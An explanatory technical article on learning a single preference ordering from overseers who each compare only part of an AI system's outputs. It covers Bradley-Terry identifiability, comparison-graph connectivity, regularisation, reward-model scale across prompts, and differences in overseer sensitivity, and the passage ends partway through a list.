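# Learning one preference ordering from overseers who each compare only part of an AI system's outputs

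## What fragmented judgments are and when a single ordering is needed

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too large in volume, or too difficult, for one person to check. Definitions have differed in which difficulty they emphasize. The 2016 definition by Amodei and colleagues, as given in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), concerns how to align a model during training when human attention is limited. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes ability instead, and defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Present-day agents raise both difficulties. They can work outside the reviewer's field, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that they can work faster than a person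 can review.

Much of this supervision takes the form of comparisons. An overseer, who may be a person or another AI model, looks at two outputs and picks the better one. The usual reason for using comparisons is that people often find it far easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Each overseer sees only a small part of what a busy system produces, so the comparisons arrive in groups. A group is a set of outputs that the same overseer or overseers compare with one another. Developers then pool the groups and treat them as evidence about a single ordering of all outputs, from best to worst, although the pooled comparisons may not contain such an ordering.

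### Why the judgments come in fragments

One cause of fragmented judgments is that human experts specialise more narrowly as their fields get harder. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on this observation with a scheme in which each expert checks a single answer option. In the paper's example, a cardiologist can say that a case has nothing to do with the heart but cannot name the actual disease. If that cardiologist and an oncologist compared an AI system's diagnostic reports, each could rank the reports in their own specialty, but neither could say whether the best cardiology report is better than the best oncology report.

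Limited time is another cause. Bowman and colleagues gave participants in an experiment an artificial limit of five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words. The story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they had to rely on an AI assistant to find the relevant parts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) faced a practical limit in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, for which they trained a model at OpenAI to summarise whole novels. They estimated that having people read each book before judging would make every data point over 50 times as expensive.

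They avoided the cost by splitting the task. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. A model summarised the passages, then summarised the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Labelers compared two summaries of the same piece of text, which they could do quickly without reading the rest of the book. They made many comparisons this way, but none between summaries of different passages. That probably did little harm, because each training task only required a better summary of one piece of text.

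Splitting up a judgment is harder when someone has to combine the parts afterwards. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing schemes for dividing up safety research done by AI agents may fail because they have no good method for aggregating correlated evidence. The paper is concerned with mistaken verdicts on whether the next model is safe, which is a different problem from ranking outputs, but a combined ranking can also be wrong even when every individual judgment is correct.

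Convention is another reason judgments are fragmented. When developers collect preference data for language models, they typically show an overseer two responses to one prompt, and each response appears in only one comparison. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that N responses therefore yield N/2 comparisons. They find no inherent advantage in taking both responses from the same prompt, but that remains the common practice.

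### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into an ordering, most researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has a long history in ranking sports teams. It gives each output a score *r* and makes the chance that an overseer prefers output *i* to output *j* depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

These scores are measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds in favour of one output over another. If *i* scores 2 and *j* scores 1, the difference is one logit, so the odds in favour of *i* are about 2.7 to 1 and an overseer should pick *i* about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%. Comparisons can determine only the differences between scores, so anyone fitting the model has to choose the zero point arbitrarily.

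Sun and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that every response has one fixed value, that each annotator perceives this value with a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution. In this model, all overseers share one standard and depart from it at random. Real overseers may not behave like this, but Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting the model still yields the closest Bradley-Terry approximation to the overseers' actual preferences. Closeness is measured only on the pairs that overseers compared, with each pair weighted by how often they compared it.

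### The comparison graph and a running example

A comparison graph shows which pairs those are. It has a point for each output and a line between any two outputs that someone has compared. A connected part of the graph with no line to the rest is called a component.

In a simple example, two overseers judge six outputs from one AI system. Overseer A compares a1, a2 and a3 with one another and ranks them in that order, best first. Overseer B does the same with b1, b2 and b3. Nobody compares an *a* with a *b*, so six of the 15 possible pairs are compared and nine are not. A graph with a line between each compared pair has two separate components, one for each overseer.

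Any ordering of the six that keeps a1 above a2 above a3, and b1 above b2 above b3, is consistent with everything the overseers reported. There are 20 such orderings, including one that ranks every *a* above every *b* and one that does the reverse. Output a1 could be anywhere from best to fourth best. The Bradley-Terry model does not narrow this down, because if scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit both trios, then 2, 1 and 0 for the *a*s and 7, 6 and 5 for the *b*s fit the comparisons equally well.

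A cross-group comparison, say of a2 with b2, would join the two components. That line would be a bridge, meaning that removing it would disconnect the graph again. An output that appears in both overseers' sets would also connect them. How much we can infer from either link about the ordering across the two groups depends partly on whether A and B judge by the same standard.

Real comparison graphs range from dense to almost empty. In the graph for Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two AI models, each point is a whole model. Sun and colleagues cite a count of 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons there, an average of over 26,000 per model. The usual training dataset is at the other extreme. If each of its N responses appears in only one comparison, the graph has N/2 components, each a single line joining two responses.

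Comparisons can also be sparse within a single prompt. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines datasets that pair the best of N sampled responses with some other response. As N grows, the comparison graph tends towards a star with the best response at its centre. If the other response is always the worst of the sample, the graph tends towards a single line between best and worst, with very few comparisons among the responses in between.

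### How comparisons train a reward model

A reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores a response to a prompt. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They run it on two responses to the same prompt, the one the overseer chose and the one the overseer rejected. The loss for that pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the overseer's choice:

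$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one logit higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one logit lower. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over the dataset. Developers then use the scores as the reward for training another language model by reinforcement learning, or to select good responses.

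This loss doesn't tie the scores for one prompt to the scores for another. Adding any constant to all the scores for a single prompt leaves the loss unchanged, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) explain in *Poolwise*. The trained network still returns a number for any response to any prompt, on what looks like one scale, because it computes scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues point out that N/2 comparisons are far too few to estimate a separate score for each of N responses, so the network has to predict scores from features shared by responses in different components. The scale across prompts therefore comes from what the network learned about those features, and the dataset contains no comparison that could be used to check it.

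### Which uses need a global order

Many uses don't need the missing information. Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt, for example, requires only an ordering of those responses.

Lambert illustrates the difference with five prompts, each with four scored responses. Taking the top response per prompt gives one from every prompt. Taking the five highest scores overall gives two responses to prompt 3 and none to prompt 5, whose best score is 0.6. Adding 0.3 to all four scores for prompt 5 would not change the training loss or the winner within any prompt, but the overall top five would then include two responses to prompt 5 and none to prompt 1.

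The table below groups common uses by how such a shift affects them. Most of it follows Modrzejewski and Radzikowski. The last row extends their reasoning to review queues, which take items from the top until the reviewers' working hours run out.

| Use | Order it needs | Effect if all scores in one group rise equally |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of several responses to one prompt | Local | None |
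| Ranking models by average score on identical prompts | Global among models, with the common prompts as the link | Cancels out |
| Ranking models that answered different prompts | Global | The ranking can change |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool of responses | Global | Different responses stay in |
| One acceptance threshold for all tasks | Global | More of that group passes |
| Deciding which of many transcripts to review first | Global | That group moves up the queue |

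Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured how useful the cross-prompt part of the scores is. They ran six public reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the top 30% by score. Then they subtracted from each prompt's scores the average score of some separately generated responses to that prompt, which doesn't change the order of responses within a prompt, and selected again. The average rating of the selected set fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. So, at least for this kind of data, the original scores contained useful information across prompts, even for the three models that had learned only from pairwise preferences and whose loss didn't require it.

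How well a reward model orders responses to the same prompt is a poor guide to how well it selects responses across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models in otherwise matched runs, giving only some of them each prompt's average human rating as a target. Among the larger models, those trained without this target ordered slightly more same-prompt pairs correctly (76.1% against 75.3%), but the responses they selected across prompts were rated 0.118 points lower.

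Thresholds also transferred poorly. A cutoff that kept 30% of responses on one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35% on the other half, and 46 to 60% on the successor dataset HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of that increase may reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, so it can't all be attributed to a drifting scale. The stability of model rankings depended heavily on the reward model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had five language models answer different mixes of prompts, in 20 random assignments, and ranked them by average score. The ranking differed from the one on the full set of prompts in none of the 20 assignments for some reward models and in as many as 12 for others.

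Different reward models do not share a scale either. *RewardBench 2* (2025) avoids this problem by converting each reward model's scores into ranks within each prompt and then averaging the ranks. This method uses only the order of scores within a prompt, but an average rank means little unless the models being ranked were compared against similar models on each prompt.

How much this matters for training is still unclear. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some language models on responses selected with the original scores and others on responses selected with the adjusted scores. Only 30% of the responses in the combined selections appeared in both, yet they detected no difference between the resulting models. The effect on a review queue is more direct, because a transcript ranked too low goes unread.

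Suppose the six outputs of the running example are transcripts, A and B have ranked their own transcripts by how alarming they look, and a reviewer has time to read two. The two local rankings don't determine whether the reviewer should read a1 and a2, a1 and b1, or b1 and b2. Whether anyone can do better depends on three things. The first is identifiability, which is whether an unlimited number of comparisons of the available kind would determine a single ordering. Any part of the ordering that is not identifiable stays unknown however many more such comparisons overseers add. The second is how inconsistency spreads. If overseer A prefers a1 to a2, a2 to a3, and a3 to a1, the inconsistency might affect only the ordering of the *a*s, or it might also change where the *b*s are placed. The third is the loss of precision when only a few comparisons link the groups. Pukdee and colleagues identify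 two things that govern how much data learning needs. These are the margin by which overseers prefer one output in a pair to the other, and connectivity, a measure of how well the comparisons link all the outputs, which is zero in the running example.

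## Proofs about identifiability when overseers share one standard

The most favourable case is when overseers A and B judge by the same standard, since differences in taste or sensitivity only make the problem harder. With a shared standard, each output has one true score, and both overseers' comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry formula with those scores. Even then, nobody can recover a single ordering from comparisons alone unless the groups of outputs that A and B compare overlap or someone compares an output from one group with an output from the other.

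### Why comparisons cannot order disconnected groups

Take one component of the comparison graph and add the same constant *k* to the score of every output in it. For any two outputs *i* and *j* that an overseer compared inside the component, the difference stays the same:

$$(r_i + k) - (r_j + k) = r_i - r_j$$

For two outputs outside the component, neither score has changed. No comparison in the data pairs an output inside the component with one outside, because that would have put both in the same component. The new scores therefore give every comparison the same probability as the old ones. This holds for any *k*, including values that rank the whole component above or below all other outputs. Repeating the same comparisons gives more precise estimates of the score differences within components, but no information about *k*.

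In *Spectral MLE*, Chen and Suh (2015) trace this observation to a 1957 paper by L. R. Ford. The argument assumes only that preferences depend on differences between scores, so it also applies to the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the curve of the normal distribution instead of the logistic curve.

A graph with *c* components leaves *c* additive constants free, one per component. One constant only sets the zero point of the whole scale, while the other *c* − 1 determine how the components rank against each other. Each cross-group comparison joins at most two components, so connecting the graph takes at least *c* − 1 such comparisons. Once the graph is connected, unlimited comparisons determine the score difference between any two outputs. The log-odds give the difference for each compared pair, and these differences can be added along a path between the two outputs.

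Linking all the responses in ordinary preference data would take many more comparisons. If 10,000 responses appear in 5,000 separate pairs, overseers would have to make at least 4,999 more comparisons before the graph alone could determine one ordering.

### Ford's condition for finite scores

A connected graph guarantees an answer when data are unlimited, but with a finite number of comparisons the fit can still fail to give finite scores. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games against another. If *p* is the probability of winning one game, the probability of this record is *p*⁵, which is largest at *p* = 1. In the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 1 requires an infinite gap between the two players' scores.

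Ford found the exact condition that rules this out. However the outputs are split into two non-empty sets, each set must contain an output that some overseer preferred to an output in the other set. Bong and Rinaldo (2022), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit Ernst Zermelo with the same result in 1929 and give the equivalent condition that a chain of such preferences must lead from every output to every other.

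The condition is necessary because no finite scores fit best when one side has won every comparison against the other. Raising all of the winning side's scores by the same amount makes each of those wins more probable and leaves the probabilities of results within each side unchanged. If each side has beaten the other, pushing their scores apart eventually makes some observed result very improbable, so the best-fitting gap is finite.

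The running example fails the condition even within a group, because overseer A always puts a1 first, so a1 never loses to a2 or a3. The model therefore has a finite estimate of how far apart two outputs are only if overseers sometimes contradict themselves or each other.

Links between groups of very different quality are especially likely to fail. If overseers compare the two outputs joined by a bridge ten times, all ten results go the same way about 4% of the time when the outputs are one logit apart and about 62% of the time when they are three logits apart. Bong and Rinaldo proved a general bound on the risk of failure in terms of the graph's layout and the gaps between the scores.

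### What rankings without distances determine

Often overseers report only an order. Suppose that A's and B's rankings of their own trios are correct, and that any cross-group comparison is free of error. Merging the rankings amounts to choosing which three of the six positions go to the *a*s, which accounts for the earlier count of

$$\binom{6}{3} = 20$$

orderings. How much one cross-group comparison helps depends on which pair it involves and how it turns out. The last column of the table returns to the reviewer who has time to read two transcripts.

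| Cross-group result | Orderings left | Possible top two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | a1 and a2, a1 and b1, or b1 and b2 |
| b1 beats a3 | 19 | The same three possibilities |
| a2 beats b2 | 10 | a1 and a2, or a1 and b1 |
| a3 beats b1 | 1 | a1 and a2 |

If the worst *a* beats the best *b*, every *a* is above every *b* and the ordering is complete. The opposite result excludes only that one ordering. Comparing the two middle outputs, a2 and b2, is safer because either result leaves ten orderings. The numbers are equal because swapping the letters *a* and *b* turns each ordering with a2 above b2 into one with b2 above a2.

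An overseer can find the complete order by repeatedly comparing the best remaining *a* with the best remaining *b* and putting the winner in the next position. Each comparison places one output, and the last output needs no comparison, so the procedure takes at most five.

Any method for merging two ranked groups of *n* outputs needs 2*n* − 1 comparisons in the worst case, or 199 for two groups of 100. Suppose the true order is a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3, where the a's are one group and the b's are the other. Each of the five neighbouring pairs contains one output from each group. Swapping two neighbours produces another ordering that agrees with every comparison except the one between those two, so an overseer has to compare all five pairs to be sure of the order. The same reasoning applies to larger groups.

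The reviewer with time for only two transcripts needs much less. An overseer can compare a2 with b1. If a2 wins, the reviewer should read a1 and a2. If b1 wins, it belongs in the top two, and comparing a1 with b2 decides the other place. This never takes more than two comparisons, so it helps to know how the ordering will be used before collecting links.

### How Bradley-Terry manages with one cross-group pair

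The Bradley-Terry model can recover the whole order from a single cross-group pair, provided overseers compare that pair many times. Suppose repeated comparisons within each group give scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the *a*s and, on a separate scale, 2, 1 and 0 for the *b*s. Overseers then compare a2 with b2 many times and prefer a2 82% of the time. The log-odds of 82% are about 1.5, so a2 should score 1.5 logits above b2. If the *b*s keep their scores, the *a*s' scores become 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

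The order is now a1, a2, b1, a3, b2, b3. Nobody compared b1 with a3, but b1 is half a logit higher in the model. Knowing only that a2 is better than b2 would have left ten possible orderings.

The extra information comes from how often the choices vary. If an overseer picks a2 every time, the choices show how the options are ordered but don't give a finite distance between them. Asking an AI judge the same question again adds no information if it always gives the same answer.

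Turning frequencies into distances also requires an assumption about how distances add up. As Pukdee and colleagues formulate it, preferences fit a Bradley-Terry model if and only if we can assign each output a positive number such that the odds between any two compared outputs equal the ratio of their numbers. Comparisons on a bridge always satisfy this condition, because we can match the odds observed there by multiplying all the numbers on one side by the same factor, so the data cannot test the step that joins the groups.

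The choice of curve can change the ranking. Suppose overseers prefer a1 to a2 in 70% of comparisons, a2 to b2 in 70%, and b1 to b2 in 85%. The Bradley-Terry model places a1 1.69 logits above b2 and b1 1.73 logits above b2, so b1 ranks ahead of a1. The Thurstone-Mosteller model converts the same percentages into distances of 1.05 for a1 and 1.04 for b1 on its own scale, so a1 ranks ahead of b1.

A mistake about such a close pair would do little harm. It is riskier to assume that a logit means the same thing for A as for B, because if that is false, the ordering can misplace outputs that are far apart.

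### How regularisation orders groups that nobody compared

Software can return an ordering of disconnected groups anyway. Analysts often fit the model with regularisation, a penalty on extreme scores that keeps the estimates finite when Ford's condition fails. In the common ridge version, which Glickman uses as a benchmark, the fit maximises

$$\ell(r) - \lambda \sum_i r_i^2$$

where ℓ(*r*) is the log-probability of the observed comparisons and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A Bayesian prior, meaning an assumption about the scores made before seeing data, has much the same effect. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the most probable scores under a prior are a regularised estimate. One popular prior is equivalent to adding two fictitious comparisons for each output, one won and one lost, as *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*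 (2022) explains. The opponent in these comparisons, which Glickman calls a phantom player, has a fixed score of zero.

Adding a constant to every score in a disconnected component leaves ℓ(*r*) unchanged, so the penalty alone determines the constant. The penalty is a sum of squares, which is smallest when the component's average score is zero. Ridge regularisation therefore gives the *a*s and the *b*s the same average score, even if every *a* is far better than every *b*.

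The resulting order can depend on how much data each overseer supplied. Suppose A compares every pair of *a*s ten times, always with the same results, while B compares every pair of *b*s once. With one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per output, the fitted scores are 2.48, 0 and −2.48 for the *a*s and 0.91, 0 and −0.91 for the *b*s. The model gives a1 an 83% chance of beating b1 only because A made more comparisons. If the numbers of comparisons were swapped, b1 would be the likelier winner.

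Testing the fit on held-out comparisons won't reveal the problem, because those comparisons also fall within groups and their probabilities are the same for every value of the constant. Glickman recommends checking the graph for disconnected or nearly disconnected components, which does reveal the problem. He also suggests comparing several kinds of regularisation and treating agreement between them as support for the conclusions. This agreement could be misleading for disconnected groups, because the methods he considers all pull scores towards a common centre.

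A prior can still be a sensible way to use outside knowledge. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, asks that a prior stay the same when two teams are swapped. This is reasonable if nothing distinguishes the teams in advance. But if a developer knows that B's transcripts came from a riskier deployment, the prior could place the *b*s higher. The ordering across groups would then depend on that knowledge, and anyone reporting the results should say so.

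When groups are weakly connected, their combined ranking can also be sensitive to the amount of regularisation. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives an example with four objects. Object 1 beat object 2 in two of three comparisons, and object 4 beat object 3 in two of three. The only other comparison was a win by object 1 over object 4. An earlier method regularises by adding fictitious wins in both directions to every pair, including pairs that nobody compared. Adding 0.1 wins in each direction gave the order 1, 2, 4, 3, but adding 0.5 gave 1, 4, 2, 3.

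Yan's alternative adds fictitious wins only to pairs that someone did compare. He proved that this gives a unique answer if and only if the graph is connected, so the lack of a unique answer for disconnected groups reveals the missing link. In his example, the order was 1, 2, 4, 3 at all six strengths he tried.

### Reporting only what the comparisons determine

An honest system could report a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others open. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe a way to compute one. Draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, then look for chains of arrows between each two outputs:

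- If chains run in both directions, the model estimates a probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- If chains run in only one direction, the estimated probability is exactly 1 for the output at the start of the chain.
- If there is no chain in either direction, any probability from 0 to 1 fits equally well. Butler and Whelan call this probability "arbitrary".

In the running example, this procedure orders the six pairs within groups and leaves all nine cross-group pairs open. If a2 is then ranked above b2, both a1 and a2 must rank above both b2 and b3, which settles four of the nine pairs and leaves five open.

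A system could also report the range of positions each output could hold. Output a1 can initially rank anywhere from first to fourth, but after a2 beats b2, it must be first or second. The reviewer with time for two transcripts can safely start with a1, and the system can ask an overseer to compare a2 with b1 to choose the other transcript.

The estimated probability of 1 can be misleading because a single comparison can produce it, and the overseer might have made a mistake or might choose differently next time. A useful report would therefore show how many comparisons support each part of the partial order.

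### The free constant for each prompt

Without shared features, reward-model training leaves one constant free for each prompt. This follows from the shift argument, because the responses to each prompt form one component of the comparison graph. If overseers compared four responses to a prompt only as two separate pairs, those responses would form two components, and two constants would be free for that prompt.

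Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that, depending on the choice of constants, differences between prompts can account for none of the variation in scores or almost all of it, without changing the training loss. On the HelpSteer2 validation set, they estimated that differences between prompts made up 34 to 64% of the variance in the scores of six reward models, but about 0% of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. Much of the models' score variation therefore had no counterpart in the ratings, though this doesn't prove that the models select badly.

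Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same gap. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the reward that such training implies for a response *y* to a prompt *x*. In simplified notation, it is

$$\beta\,\big[\log p_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)\big] + b(x)$$

Here *p*_after and *p*_before are the probabilities that the model gives to the response after and before this training, and β controls how far training may move the model. Because *b* depends only on the prompt, it cancels in any comparison between responses to the same prompt. Using the first term alone as a score across prompts means setting *b* to zero for every prompt, a convention that the comparisons don't support over any other.

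Absolute ratings can fix the constants. Suppose a prompt has *n* responses with rewards *r* and human ratings *h*, and let *e* be the error *r* − *h*. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

Adding a constant to every reward for the prompt changes only the last term, which is smallest when the average reward equals the average rating. Training on this loss therefore fixes the average reward for each prompt. It replaces the missing comparisons with the assumption that people who rate responses to different prompts use the rating scale in the same way.

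*WildReward* (2026) takes a similar approach, using feedback from real conversations to train a reward model on one ordered scale for all prompts. Its stated aim is to let developers apply a single threshold to every query, and it reports better consistency across prompts than conventional reward models. However, the common training scale gave no clear advantage in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's test on HelpSteer. The responses its model selected had an average rating of 3.24, while the averages for the six other models ranged from 3.20 to 3.33.

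### Links made by shared features

Features of the text can connect responses that nobody compared. The simplest case is a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Write φ for the list of an output's features and *w* for the list of weights. The Bradley-Terry formula becomes

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (\phi_i - \phi_j)}}$$

Sun and colleagues point out that fitting this model is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features. The formula has no separate score for each output, so comparisons in one group can provide information about another.

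Unlimited comparisons determine the weights *w* if and only if the feature differences span the whole feature space. With *d* features, the data must contain *d* differences, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. If the differences do not span the space, some non-zero vector *v* has a zero dot product with every difference in the data, so *w* + *v* predicts every comparison exactly as *w* does. If they span the space, the log-odds of the comparisons give enough independent equations to solve for *w*.

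The data may determine how two outputs compare even if some weights remain unknown. This happens when the difference between the two outputs' features is a weighted sum of the feature differences between pairs of outputs that overseers have compared. Connectivity in the comparison graph is a special case of this rule. If each output has its own feature, equal to 1 for that output and 0 for all others, such a sum exists only when a path in the graph connects the two outputs.

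Suppose the six outputs are diagnostic reports, with cardiology reports going to A and oncology reports to B. The only feature is the number of claims that the patient's records support: 6, 4 and 1 for the *a*s, and 5, 3 and 2 for the *b*s. If comparisons within the groups show that each supported claim adds half a logit, the scores are 3, 2 and 0.5 for the *a*s and 2.5, 1.5 and 1 for the *b*s. These scores rank all six reports in the order a1, b1, a2, b2, b3, a3, with no comparisons between the groups.

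If we add a second feature that equals 1 for oncology reports and 0 for cardiology reports, the comparisons cannot determine its weight, because the feature is constant within each group and therefore zero in every feature difference. A weight of 3 puts every *b* above every *a*, while a weight of −3 does the reverse. Leaving the feature out of the model amounts to assuming that its weight is zero. The weight serves as the free constant between the groups, and repeated comparisons of one *a* with one *b* would determine it.

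The same thing happens with any feature that is the same for every response to a prompt, such as the prompt's topic, language or difficulty. If overseers only compare responses to the same prompt, their comparisons cannot show whether a good answer to a hard question should score higher than a good answer to an easy one.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, warn about this problem for whole domains. They write that if a dataset compares poems only with poems and code only with code, "cross-domain utility comparison is not grounded". Their own method uses extra signals, such as response times, to estimate how strong each preference is. They say the method inherits this limitation, although the extra signals may help when data are scarce. The shift argument explains why such signals can't remove the problem by themselves. The strength of a preference between two poems is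 still a difference between their scores, so adding a constant to every poem's score leaves it unchanged.

The problem can be hard to spot when each domain has its own features. Suppose a linear model scores poems by their rhymes and programs by the tests they pass, with each feature set to zero in the other domain. Comparisons within the domains determine both weights, so the model appears to rank poems against programs, but that ranking depends on where the scales start. If the developer grades rhymes from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4, every poem's score changes by the same amount. Predictions within each domain stay the same, but some poems may now rank above programs that used to rank above them.

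Neural reward models learn their own features, which makes it harder to check what the comparisons determine. Pukdee and colleagues prove that unlimited training recovers the true preferences if they follow a Bradley-Terry model that the network can represent, but the proof covers only the kinds of pairs that appear in the data. A network that reads the prompt may also be able to add a different constant to its rewards for each prompt.

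Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every HelpSteer prompt with one fixed instruction and used reward models to score the responses again. The correlation across prompts between average model scores and average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, which suggests that the models relied on the prompt. Their original scores may have reflected how well each response answered its prompt. This varies within prompts, so comparisons can determine its effect. The scores may also have reflected the prompt's topic or difficulty, whose effect the comparisons do not determine. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

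## Proofs about identifiability when overseers have different standards

Real overseers rarely share one standard. Suppose each overseer follows the Bradley-Terry model, but with scores of their own. We can then write overseer *k*'s score for output *i* as

$$s_{ki} = c_k + \gamma_k\,\mu_i + t_{ki}$$

μ is the quality of the output on a common scale. The constant *c* is the overseer's severity, and γ is the overseer's sensitivity, meaning how strongly their choices respond to a given difference in quality. The last term, *t*, is the overseer's taste, which covers whatever they like or dislike about this output beyond its common quality.

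### Severity, sensitivity and taste

Severity affects numerical ratings but not comparisons, where *c* cancels out of the difference between two scores. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one user who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates the same films 7, 8 and 9. Both put the films in the same order, but if only the first user had rated the best film and only the second had rated the worst, the two films would tie at 7. Using ratings to fix the free constant between two groups therefore assumes that the raters are equally severe.

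An overseer's sensitivity does not cancel out when they compare two outputs. If the outputs are one unit apart in quality, an overseer with a sensitivity of 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and an overseer with a sensitivity of 2 picks it 88% of the time. They agree on the order, but one logit from the second overseer corresponds to half as large a difference in quality as one logit from the first.

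Low sensitivity also can't be distinguished from noise using choices alone. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) models a choice as a true quality gap plus random error whose typical size varies from prompt to prompt. The choices determine only the gap divided by the typical error size, so doubling both leaves the expected choices unchanged. Even a single overseer may therefore not have a single scale. If someone judges less reliably outside their own field, their choices there will imply smaller gaps, even if the outputs differ just as much in quality.

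If A values brevity and B values detail, their tastes may lead them to rank a pair in opposite orders even if neither ever makes a mistake. Taste also has a separate value for every combination of overseer and output, so without further assumptions, A's comparisons give no information about how B would rank outputs that B has not seen.

### What shared outputs determine

Leave taste aside for now, and suppose that A and B differ only in severity and sensitivity. Their sets have one output in common, *s*. Overseer A prefers some output *a* to *s* 82% of the time, a gap of 1.5 logits. Overseer B prefers another output *b* to *s* 73% of the time, a gap of one logit. If we set the quality of *s* to zero, then

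$$\mu_a = \frac{1.5}{\gamma_A}, \qquad \mu_b = \frac{1}{\gamma_B}$$

If A and B are equally sensitive, *a* is better. If A is twice as sensitive as B, then *a* is only 0.75 above *s* on B's scale, and *b* is better. More comparisons of the same kind cannot show which output is better, because they only make the estimates of 1.5 for *a* and 1 for *b* more precise. The shared output *s* fixes the offset between the two overseers' scales but not the ratio between their units.

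A single shared output *s* is enough to order some pairs. If *a* beats *s* and *b* loses to *s*, then *a* is better than *b* for any positive values of the two overseers' sensitivities. Two outputs stay unordered only if both beat *s* or both lose to *s*.

A second shared output, *t*, supplies the missing ratio. Suppose A places *s* two logits above *t* and B places it one logit above. Both gaps reflect the same difference in quality, so A is twice as sensitive as B, and *b* is better than *a*. If *s* and *t* are equally good, both gaps are zero and the ratio is undefined. If they are nearly equal, sampling error in the two small gaps makes the ratio unreliable. They shouldn't be too far apart either, because if an overseer always chooses the same one, the gap has no finite estimate.

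The same weakness affects the earlier reconstruction of the running example from a single cross-group pair. That calculation put a2 1.5 logits above b2 and gave the order a1, a2, b1, a3, b2, b3. Suppose A made the cross-group comparison and B is only half as sensitive as A, so that one logit on B's scale equals two on A's. On A's scale, the *b*s move from 2, 1 and 0 to 3, 1 and −1, while the *a*s stay at 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Output b1 now ranks above a2, so a reviewer with time for two transcripts should read a1 and b1 instead of a1 and a2. If a third overseer made the cross-group comparison, even the distance between a2 and b2 would be in unknown units.

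The ratio would also be unreliable if A and B had different tastes, since that alone might make their gaps between *s* and *t* differ. A third shared output gives a partial check. If their tastes are the same, B's gaps among the three outputs must be a fixed multiple of A's. If A's gaps are 2 logits and 1 logit, B's might be 1 and 0.5, but not 1 and −0.5. Passing this check doesn't show that A and B would agree about the outputs they don't share.

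### Consensus, sensitivity and taste in one model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, allow for taste but restrict its form. In their model, overseer *k*'s score for output *i* is

$$s_{ki} = \gamma_k\,\mu_i + \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} U_{k\ell}\,V_{i\ell}$$

The sum replaces the free taste term with a small number *r* of traits on which overseers disagree. *V* measures how much of a trait an output has, and *U* measures how much the overseer favours that trait. With *r* = 0, overseers differ only in sensitivity.

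Many combinations of these quantities produce the same scores, so Yu and colleagues add rules that single out one of them:

- The consensus scores μ sum to zero over the outputs, and so do the values of each trait. This removes the arbitrary zero point.
- The sensitivities average 1 over the overseers, and the overseers' weights on each trait sum to zero. This makes μ the plain average of the overseers' scores.
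- Trait values have a zero dot product with μ. Whatever part of an overseer's scores runs parallel to the consensus therefore counts as sensitivity, and only the remainder counts as disagreement.
- The traits have a standard size, are at right angles to one another, and come in order of how much disagreement each explains. This excludes equivalent descriptions of the same disagreement.

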